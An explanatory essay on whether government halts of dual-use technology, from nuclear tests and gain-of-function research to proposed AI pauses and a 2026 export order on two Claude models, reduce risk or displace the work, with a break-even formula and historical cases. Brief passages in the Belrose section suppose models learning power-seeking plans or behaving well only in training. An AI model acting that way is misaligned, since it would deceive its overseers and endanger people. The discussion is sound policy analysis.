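# Government Halts of Dual-Use Technology on Safety Grounds: Do They Reduce Risk or Displace the Work?

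## What a government halt is and how halted work can move

Governments have several times stopped or suspended scientific and technical work they judged too dangerous to continue, including nuclear test explosions, plutonium reprocessing, gene splicing and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 2026, politicians and company heads have argued over whether governments should also halt work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In each case, the question is whether a halt lowers the danger or only moves the work elsewhere, perhaps somewhere worse.

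A single halt can both reduce risk and displace the work. A laboratory that stops making a dangerous virus can no longer leak it, but a rival may take up the work. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, describes a common belief that holding some AI developers back would leave the field to less scrupulous ones. A similar concern was central to the debate of September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said they supported a slowdown. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported that smaller firms feared a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage, and that President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the idea. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wanted Washington to negotiate a freeze with Beijing instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on checking such a deal, acknowledges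 that a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to foreign progress. It argues that mutual restraint benefits both sides, but only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### What counts as a halt

Dual-use technology is technology or research that has beneficial uses but can also cause serious harm, through misuse or by accident. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris, Acton and Lin quote a narrower definition from a 2009 European Union regulation, which covers items with both civil and military uses. They contrast it with a University of Maryland proposal that also includes well-intentioned research that causes harm by accident. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applied the term to AI and gave both a military definition and a general one based on beneficial and harmful ends. The broad definition is better suited to studying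 halts because fears of accidents prompted several of them, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory does the same damage whatever the researchers intended.

A government halt is a state's decision to stop or suspend a line of work. Some halts are permanent bans and others are moratoria, which Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define as temporary or provisional prohibitions. Designing a moratorium means deciding its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds and how it ends. The stated event or finding that ends a halt is its exit condition, which may be a date, an outside event or a vote.

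Official labels are a poor guide to which kind of halt is in force. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission that considered human cloning in 1997, Cook-Deegan observed that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The European Union's official position is that it never had a moratorium on genetically modified crops, although twelve member states announced in 1999 that they would suspend approvals and no new approval came until 2004.

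Voluntary pauses by scientists and companies are different from state halts. Molecular biologists held off on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and 1975. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* records that 40 influenza researchers, from countries including China, Japan and the United States, signed a later pause on bird flu experiments. A group that pauses its own work often has only persuasion to enforce the pause, as Herzog and Parson point out, whereas a state can withhold money or prosecute. Persuasion is sometimes enough, and Cook-Deegan knew of no violation of the gene-splicing pause. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that this may not carry over to AI, because commercial rivals hold back less readily than scientific ones.

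Voluntary pauses and government halts also differ in law. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Villasenor (2023) replied in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that companies and universities may choose their own pace, but that no US government body had clear authority to compel them. A voluntary slowdown can also be challenged in court if companies agree on it together. In September 2026, NPR reported, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that an agreement to slow down broke antitrust law.

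### Whom each instrument binds

A funding pause applies to researchers who take the government's money. Gain-of-function research means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, and the disputed part concerns spread and severity in humans. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the US government stopped funding new studies of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014. The pause did not cover privately funded laboratories. But conditions tied to public money can also cover work that it does not fund. American rules on experiments with human subjects apply to researchers at any institution that has signed the federal agreement, even when the project is privately funded or takes place abroad.

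A statutory ban binds everyone in the country, while a licensing system requires certain people to get approval from an official or a board before they act. Cook-Deegan compared how three countries handled inheritable genetic changes in humans in the 1990s. Germany made them a crime. Britain put embryo research under a licensing authority that had no power to permit such changes. In the United States, a review committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present". The American committee could reverse its position with an announcement, whereas Germany would have needed a new law to lift its ban.

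Local moratoria cover the smallest area. In the 1970s, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended gene-splicing research, but the suspension applied only within the city.

A narrowly written export order can have broad effects. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the ordinary US rules on sensitive exports. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date). The order also covered foreign nationals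 inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company disabled both models for every customer.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state must then bind its own laboratories and firms. Treaties differ most in verification, which is how one party checks that another has stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a mechanism to pause AI training. It contrasts the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors, with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding understanding among states about exports of arms and dual-use goods. It concludes that voluntary measures will not hold for frontier AI because the rewards for defecting are too large.

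### Four ways for the work to move

Displacement occurs when halted work continues in another country, under another actor, by another method or at a later date. One halt can cause several kinds of displacement at once.

Halted work can move to another country, which is the route that opponents of halts mention most. In 1980 the Californian physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, in breach of American rules. A single doctor can do this by travelling, but a whole research programme also needs equipment, money and trained people at the other end. Moving is therefore harder where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a government can control a whole line of work. Advanced chips are the usual example for AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that tracks chip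 production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.

Work can also move to another actor within the same country. For most of two decades the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, and private clinics continued the work with money from patients' fees and donations. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that by withholding funds the government had lost its most direct way of influencing the field (quoted in Cook-Deegan).

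A change of method is harder to spot than a move, since the same people may stay in the same building. In 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. He destroyed the result and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was technically worse and less safe. Proposed AI rules could lead to a similar shift, because most of them limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer under such a limit has reason to look for methods that get more out of each operation or spread training across many small sites. The regime in *The Closing Window* would therefore also restrict research on those methods.

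A halt can also delay work. The delay does some good if the work resumes under better precautions, but the work may also resume faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that computing power keeps growing while both sides observe an AI pause, so a country that starts cheating in the fifth year needs less time to reach the frontier where the pause began than one that starts in the first.

The effect of a halt depends heavily on whether it stops people from developing a technology or from deploying it, which means using it or offering it to others. The regime in *The Closing Window* restricts development by forbidding training above a compute threshold, but it lets people keep running existing systems. The June 2026 order restricted deployment but not development. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* noted that the company's other models stayed available,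 so a customer who lost access could switch to one of those, or to a competitor's, the same day. Researchers and laboratories move more slowly than customers. A deployment halt also does little to restrict an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it.

### The break-even test

A halt can still reduce risk even if some of the work moves elsewhere. The result depends on how much work moves and how dangerous it is in its new location, and simple arithmetic helps separate these two factors.

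Set the risk from the work before the halt at 1. The leakage share, S, is the fraction of the halted work that continues elsewhere because of the halt. The relative hazard, h, is how dangerous a unit of moved work is compared with the same unit where it was halted. The moved work then carries a risk of S × h. A halt can also cost some protection, such as a vaccine that nobody develops or a software flaw that nobody finds in time. Call that loss B, again as a fraction of the original risk. The halt lowers risk if

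S × h + B < 1

Suppose that 40% of the work moves and that the lost protection equals 10% of the original risk, so S = 0.4 and B = 0.1. If the moved work is twice as dangerous, the sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.9 and risk falls by 10%. If it is three times as dangerous, the sum is 1.3 and risk rises by 30%. The halt increases risk when h is greater than (1 − B)/S, which is 2.25 here. If only 10% of the work moved and B stayed the same, the moved work would have to be more than nine times as dangerous for the halt to increase risk.

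Because the definition of S includes the words "because of the halt", a foreign programme that would have gone ahead anyway is not leakage, however alarming it may be. If a country loses some protection by falling behind that programme, the loss belongs in B. Arguments about China and AI often confuse this loss with leakage.

All these inputs are invented, and the test is an accounting aid, not a forecast. Its largest omission is the value of the time gained. Herzog and Parson describe a class of moratoria meant solely to give people time to assess a poorly understood risk and write rules for it. Good rules keep lowering the hazard long after the halt ends, so a halt that fails the test in its first two years could still be worthwhile.

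The relative hazard, h, is also hard to estimate. King's College London's *Have hybrid coronaviruses already been made?* cites a 2021 survey in which most countries lacked comprehensive national systems for biosafety and biosecurity, which is a reason to expect h above 1 when pathogen work leaves a well-regulated country. But the same article says that the United States, which scored high for its policies, carried them out poorly, which lowers the ratio.

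### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing cases would help, but Herzog and Parson found that no earlier study of moratoria drew on more than two; theirs used twelve. Verfassungsblog argues that observers underestimate how often restraint has happened because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. By its count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Even in known cases, it is often unclear whether a government stopped out of caution or because the project was expensive and unlikely to work.

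Secrecy biases the record the other way, because hidden work makes a halt look more complete than it was. Villasenor thought a breach of an AI training moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. In virology, the King's College article could not answer the question in its title.

Serious accidents are also rare, so they are a poor measure of whether a halt reduced risk. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, to use an invented figure, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90% with no halt and about 95% with a halt that cut the risk in half. A single decade without a disaster would not be enough to tell these two cases apart. Researchers therefore have to rely on things they can count, such as where scientists, grants and machines went. Those counts are much more informative about the leakage share than about the relative hazard.

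The table lists the main cases. The stem-cell decision rested on a moral objection rather than safety, but it is useful evidence of where halted work goes.

| Date | Who halted what | Instrument | Stated danger or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 and 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain: nuclear test explosions (from 1963, all except underground tests) | Parallel national moratoria, then a treaty | Radioactive fallout and the arms race |
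| 1969 and 1972 | United States, then the states that joined the treaty: biological weapons | Presidential decision, then a treaty | Uncontrollable spread of disease |
| 1974–77 | Scientists, then the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts: some recombinant DNA experiments | Voluntary pause, then a local moratorium | Escape of hazardous new microbes |
| 1976–77 | US Presidents Ford and Carter: commercial reprocessing of spent reactor fuel | Presidential deferral | Spread of plutonium for weapons |
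| 1999–2004 | Twelve European Union states: approvals of new genetically modified crops | Blocked authorisations | Harm to health and the environment |
| 2001 | US President George W. Bush: research on newly made embryonic stem-cell lines | Limit on federal funding | Destruction of human embryos |
| October 2014 | US government: new gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Funding pause | Laboratory accidents with enhanced viruses |
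| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority: ChatGPT's handling of Italian users' data | Emergency order | Unlawful use of personal data and risks to children |
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department: foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order | A way around safeguards on cybersecurity tasks |

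## The case that halts reduce risk

People who believe that halts work usually begin by arguing that people's decisions affect which technologies advance. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, wrote that societies can choose to hurry some technologies and hold back others. Drago was answering "The future of AI is already written", a post in which Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, argued that technology advances whatever anyone decides. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, had already made a stronger claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), writing that the world "barely pursues any technologies" of the many it could.

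The full argument has five parts. First, accidents happen roughly in proportion to the amount of dangerous work, so less work means fewer accidents. Second, followers copy leaders, so when a leading country stops, the countries behind it slow down too. Third, few people have the necessary skill and money, so most of the halted work does not resume elsewhere. Fourth, a halt gives safety methods and rules time to catch up. Fifth, a visible halt creates a norm that discourages others. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

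### Less work, fewer accidents

If every experiment on a dangerous virus carries the same small chance of an escape, halving the number of experiments roughly halves the chance of at least one escape. If the chance per experiment were 1 in 10,000, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one escape would be about 9.5% over 1,000 experiments and about 4.9% over 500.

Rick Korzekwa thought most past technologies fitted this pattern. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 AI Impacts summary of his group's case studies, he gave the example of someone worried about nuclear waste, who probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. He was less sure about AI, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. In that case, he wrote, even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

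### Why nobody may take up the halted work

The benefit of a halt lasts only if the work does not reappear elsewhere. Grace thinks economic pressure does not guarantee that someone will develop a valuable technology, though opponents of halts tend to assume it does. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould held back bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though nobody was trying to stop such work and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

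AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but refrained because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to investigate. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases, with rough estimates of what was given up by refraining.

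| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, here reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition that grew into national movements |
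| Vaccine challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that expect blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

Korzekwa mainly concluded that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He also found that limits on using a technology slow its development. Nuclear plants at first followed the usual pattern, in which the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and left less room for small design experiments, so builders learned more slowly and plants stayed expensive. When the main users of a technology stop, it also stays expensive for everyone else, which is a plausible reason for halted work not to reappear elsewhere.

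Of the three cases, geoengineering best supports the claim that a few people control a field. A small community of climate scientists held back research on it for decades by treating it as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The restraint depended on so few people that one of them could end much of it.

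These cases are weaker evidence about a halt in one country because norms, as Korzekwa noted, are often local. The French public, for example, accepts new nuclear plants much more readily than the public in Italy, which banned nuclear power. Scientists' norms cross borders more easily because scientific communities span countries.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

A government that fears losing a race will not stop, and it may be wrong about the race. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl give historical examples in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Their main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build them first.

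Germany had decided in June 1942 not to build a bomb. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the head of the German project, told a military delegation at the decisive meeting that he was sceptical. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, as recalling that production would have taken at least two years even with maximum support; Belfield and Ruhl give three to four. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, adds that Heisenberg could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

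Germany's bomb effort had never been large, although writers sometimes describe these events as scaling it down. In his 2024 history *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker reports that Heisenberg remembered the spring of 1942 as the first time large funds arrived for the research. After June, reactor work continued on a modest scale. Reed (2025), reviewing the book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, judges that the Germans "came nowhere close" to a weapon.

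The Americans did not know that Germany had dropped the idea of building an atomic bomb. They achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942, six months after Germany's decision, and in 1944 they were spending 0.4% of national income on the project. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist on the project to resign for that reason.

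The American programme then helped to create a real competitor. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the war, and Belfield argues that it could catch up that quickly only because its spies had taken so much from the Manhattan Project. Walker finds it hard to imagine the American project without reports of a German one, or a comparable Soviet effort without the American one.

Belfield and Ruhl found the same mistake in the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, a secret estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

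If a leader's programme speeds up its followers, halting it may slow them down. The leakage share in the break-even test would then be negative. With invented values of S = −0.2, h = 1 and B = 0.1, the sum is −0.1, so the halt would lower risk by slightly more than the halted work had caused.

However, the bomb is evidence that a leader can speed followers up, which doesn't quite show that it can also slow them down. Once the United States exploded a bomb, every other government knew that one could be built, and a later American halt could not have changed that. Rivals may also not believe that a leader has stopped. Belfield himself notes that the Soviet Union built up a huge secret biological weapons programme after President Nixon ended the American one.

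Readers of Belfield's essay raised two other objections. One saw hindsight bias, because as far as anyone knew at the time, a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a real possibility. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, but replied that better intelligence in 1942 would have been valuable and that the project continued even after the truth came out. Another reader pointed out that governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating rivals, as American intelligence did when it expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield accepted that critics could accuse him of choosing cases that fitted his conclusion. He said he had meant to offer a warning, not to show which mistake was more common, and no one in the exchange had figures on that.

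### When it pays to hold back

Grace used a simple game to show that racing is not always sensible, even against a real rival. In her version of an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes 10 units from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

Advanced AI could be different because it might destroy whoever builds it. Grace therefore added a 50% chance that any building at all leads to a disaster that costs both sides 10 units. If there is no disaster, the ordinary race goes ahead. The expected results for one player are:

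| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so a halt can last if each side trusts the other to keep it. This is why verification matters so much. Two governments could want the same things and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks the technology is more dangerous than the other does.

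Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI that does not share its makers' goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player who puts everything into safety will certainly lose the race, but the rival also gets half the benefit of that work. The player should still put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace admitted that her models were probably not very good and that small changes in the numbers could reverse the result. She used them to argue that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, added that the AI itself might win such a race.

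### What a delay buys

Grace doubts that anyone could prevent advanced AI forever, but she thinks even a year or two could be valuable. Safety researchers would make more progress, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020. Nuclear weapons are a larger, though speculative, example. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought them forward by a decade. He suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if they had arrived only after Stalin's death in March 1953.

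But time alone does not make a technology safer. When governments and protesters limited nuclear construction, builders also learned more slowly how to make plants safe. AI Impacts pointed out a similar problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, even though showing this would require experiments. Grace acknowledges a related argument about AI but does not claim to have settled the question. Safety research may be most useful shortly before a dangerous system appears, so a country that can pause only once might do better to wait until then.

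A halt may also affect people whom it does not bind. Korzekwa thought that if Pfizer had defied regulators and deliberately infected volunteers, the damage to its reputation among doctors might have destroyed the company. Grace's best example is the genetic modification of humans, which could give a country an advantage but which most countries have barely pursued, even without an explicit agreement among them. China imprisoned a scientist there who had edited the genes of babies.

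Norms work less well when outsiders cannot see who is breaking them. Korzekwa noted that a nuclear plant is easy to recognise during construction, but a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

### Were the restrained technologies worth having?

Perhaps people gave up these technologies easily because they were not very useful. Grace lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among restrained technologies, but adds that they may simply not be useful. Many of the examples in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay raise the same doubt. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it is hard to think of a military need for it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas also discusses electric cars, though nobody was stopping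 those for safety. The essay attributes their failure in the early twentieth century to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries seem a simpler explanation.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about AI Impacts' own cases was similar. Society may gain trillions of dollars from a technology even if no single company or government can collect much of that money. Earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Korzekwa could not tell whether the temptation in his cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He expected companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering, so these cases may make restraint on AI look easier than it would be.

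The lists also favor successful halts, so neither can show how often an attempted halt succeeds. AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted and did not collect a matching set of failed attempts. Maas's roughly 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation, are also cases of delay, restraint or abandonment.

Apart from the selection problem, a halt can last for decades without making anyone safer. Grace's list includes a US ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Korzekwa thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support the current rules on nuclear safety, and his group's estimates count lives lost to restraint on nuclear power and challenge trials. In the terms of the break-even test, little work moved elsewhere in these cases (S was small), but the loss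 of protection (B) was large. Although these cases help to show that halts can hold, they are poor evidence that halts reduce risk.

Supporters can answer some of these objections. A list of successes refutes the claim that nobody can ever stop a valuable technology, though it doesn't give a success rate. Maas also thinks people are too quick to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Motives are often hard to establish, but he found a few cases in which governments appear to have stopped because of risks, treaty commitments or public pressure. As for usefulness, Grace replies that a technology likely to kill its makers isn't useful to them either, so if they understood the danger, they would have no more reason to build it than any other worthless machine. Her reply holds only if the makers believe the warning and the harm would reach them too.

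Maas judges the record of restraint "better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests", but he does not expect AI to be an easy case. Several technologies that states abandoned needed years of work before they could produce anything useful, and often a single institution controlled the whole project. AI developers can sell what they build along the way, and many organisations are developing AI at once.

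## The case that halts move the work to worse places

Opponents of halts think displacement is close to certain in AI, which has many developers and a ready market. A halt leaves demand for the technology intact, so customers and governments pay someone else to supply it. Skilled staff and investors can move abroad, and some can work for a foreign laboratory without leaving home. The laboratories that obey tend to be the careful ones, so less careful laboratories continue the work. The government that ordered the halt loses influence over safety standards, as the US government did when it would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation. It knows less about what the remaining developers are doing, and its own scientists stop learning how to defend against the technology. The inputs to the technology get better and cheaper during the halt, so progress jumps when it ends.

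In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the possibility that the work continues despite a pause, "just elsewhere", perhaps under "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) attributes the AI race to capital, fear and expertise "that no single regulator commands".

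### Inventions made more than once

The belief that someone else will do the work anyway has roots in the sociology of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked. They thought that an invention would arrive once its preconditions were in place and that no single inventor was necessary.

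In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that only one person appears to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton thought a discovery became almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem.

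If this is right, a government that stops its own scientists removes some of the people looking for the answer, but the knowledge, the tools and the reason to look remain. Others can still make the discovery, so no single actor can prevent it for good.

However, the theory is a much weaker guide to how long the discovery will take. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. If funders kept reducing the number of scientists on a problem, he wrote, its solution might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was criticising officials who wanted to save money by avoiding duplicate research, but a halt also reduces the number of researchers.

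Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a halt stops five of the teams, that chance falls to 41% and the average wait rises from about 1.5 years to 2.4. Success within ten years is more than 99% likely either way, so in this invented example the halt delays a practically inevitable discovery by almost a year. Merton also thought that one scientist of genius could do the work of many lesser ones, so a halt that covers the best people could cause a longer delay than a head count suggests.

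The historical evidence for inevitability also has gaps. Ogburn and Thomas were looking for duplicated inventions, so their list can't show what share of all inventions were duplicated. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* concedes that convincing proof would require running history more than once. The steamboat and the electric railway are also weak evidence of what happens under a halt, since their inventors were not working around one.

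### Belrose's case against an AI pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the fullest early statement of this view for AI in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), a response to the campaign for a pause that followed the open letter of March 2023. She argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely by weakening safety research, making later progress more sudden, and pushing work underground or into countries with looser rules.

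Her argument about safety research concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Researchers make progress by noticing that a model misbehaves, correcting it and checking the result. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and mostly worked on theory, little of which she thought helped. She also doubted that anyone could stop work on capabilities without stopping work on alignment, because the same methods often advance both.

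The years before GPT-3 are an imperfect comparison, because researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and a pause that began now would leave them with models much more capable than GPT-4. Bostrom thinks a pause improves safety most at a late stage, when developers have a dangerous system to test but have not yet released it widely. So Belrose's objection is stronger against an early pause than a late one.

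Belrose was also optimistic about what would happen without a pause. She called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's behaviour. She expected it to remove any secret plan to kill people, since such a plan would not help the model score better. One reader replied that training rewards planning, and that a very good planner might conclude that power, or even murder, was useful. The reader also thought researchers lacked tools to tell reliably whether a model had learned to behave well everywhere or only in training. Belrose thought the evidence from language models suggested that they would behave well in new situations too. If she is wrong, ordinary progress is more dangerous than she supposed, and the extra time from a pause is worth more.

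The displacement argument rests on the difference between an ideal pause and the kind governments would probably adopt. An ideal pause would cover every country capable of building powerful AI. Belrose thought this very unlikely, because each country could gain a great deal by refusing to join or by cheating. She rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than those weapons.

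She therefore assumed that only some Western countries would pause, and made several predictions:

- The researchers who care least about safety would join laboratories based in other countries, perhaps working remotely.
- Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would use computers abroad to avoid detection.
- Other governments would promote their own AI industries in the hope of getting ahead.
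- Legal laboratories would exploit loopholes, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.
- Safety researchers would need government approval for work that might also advance capabilities, which would slow them down.

The pause would also become harder to enforce as hardware became cheaper and smaller. As other countries caught up, politicians would face pressure to end it quickly.

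Some readers saw a national pause as a stopgap that would give governments time to agree on international rules. Belrose replied that they could not assume it would lead to a global pause, and asked whether a national pause alone would be worse than no pause. She later said she would also oppose a global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

### Progress that jumps when the halt ends

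The overhang argument applies to any halt that stops one stage of the work while its inputs keep improving. For example, a ban on assembling certain viruses may not stop synthetic DNA from getting cheaper. When the halt ends, people can use the accumulated improvements at once.

Belrose worked this out for computer chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. After a long pause, developers could therefore train a model far beyond any they had studied, with little chance to find and fix its faults in smaller steps. Ending the pause gradually would help, but she thought the hardware legally available to developers would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Bostrom adds that better algorithms could also accumulate. In his extreme case, the pause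 lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control them.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the halt. At Belrose's rate, the six-month pause that the open letter requested would have produced an improvement of only about 15%. The danger of an overhang comes from missing the intermediate steps. An overhang does not by itself bring dangerous AI forward, because the chips would also have improved without a pause.

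Belrose also assumed that chips would keep improving at the old rate, because people use them for many things besides AI. But a long halt could slow that improvement by removing some of the chip industry's largest customers. Similarly, builders of nuclear plants learned more slowly once they were building fewer of them. A halt that stops companies from training new models but lets them keep running old ones would probably leave a larger overhang, because those companies would still be buying chips.

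### The argument in 2026

Belrose's doubts about a realistic pause came up again in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". He expected a ban on new data centres to crash the AI market. Such a crash would also reduce demand for chips, so the overhang would be smaller than Belrose's figures suggest.

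*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critic's reply, summarizes Leicht's reasoning. Leicht thought AI was developing under fairly good conditions, with little unused computing power for developers to exploit, several competing developers, and liberal democracies in control of the supply chain. He thought a pause would put those conditions at risk. He also expected that the pause politicians were most likely to pass would be unilateral and lack important parts, such as export controls, which would make it worse than no pause.

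*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that a national pause with verifiable export controls could still be worthwhile. In the discussion of the piece, a defender of Leicht's essay replied that such controls would be hard to set up and that politicians would not need them to satisfy ordinary public hostility to AI. The defender predicted that by the time supporters of a pause realised national-security concerns would not make it international, it would be too late to stop the national one. This political forecast could be wrong, but it gives a reason to judge a halt by the version likely to pass.

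Bostrom discusses many of the same points but does not oppose every pause. In his models, the best choice is often a short pause, of months or a few years, once developers have systems ready to launch. He is more worried about broad government moratoria, especially if they exempt national security, because work could then move from civilian companies to the same country's military, where outsiders would see less of it. An international ban without tight global enforcement could leave AI development to states that refused to join and to secret programmes in states that had joined.

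### How much work would have to move

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one hurts them for no gain. If those companies stop, the remaining work is more dangerous on average, but the total danger may still fall.

If six careful laboratories each create 1 unit of risk and four careless ones each create 3, the total is 18 units, or 1.8 per laboratory. If the careful laboratories stop and nothing else changes, the average rises to 3 but the total falls to 12. The halt increases total risk only if the careless laboratories take up more than a third of the halted work. At exactly a third, they add 6 units and the total returns to 18. This matches the break-even test, because the leakage share (1/3) times the relative hazard (3)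 equals 1.

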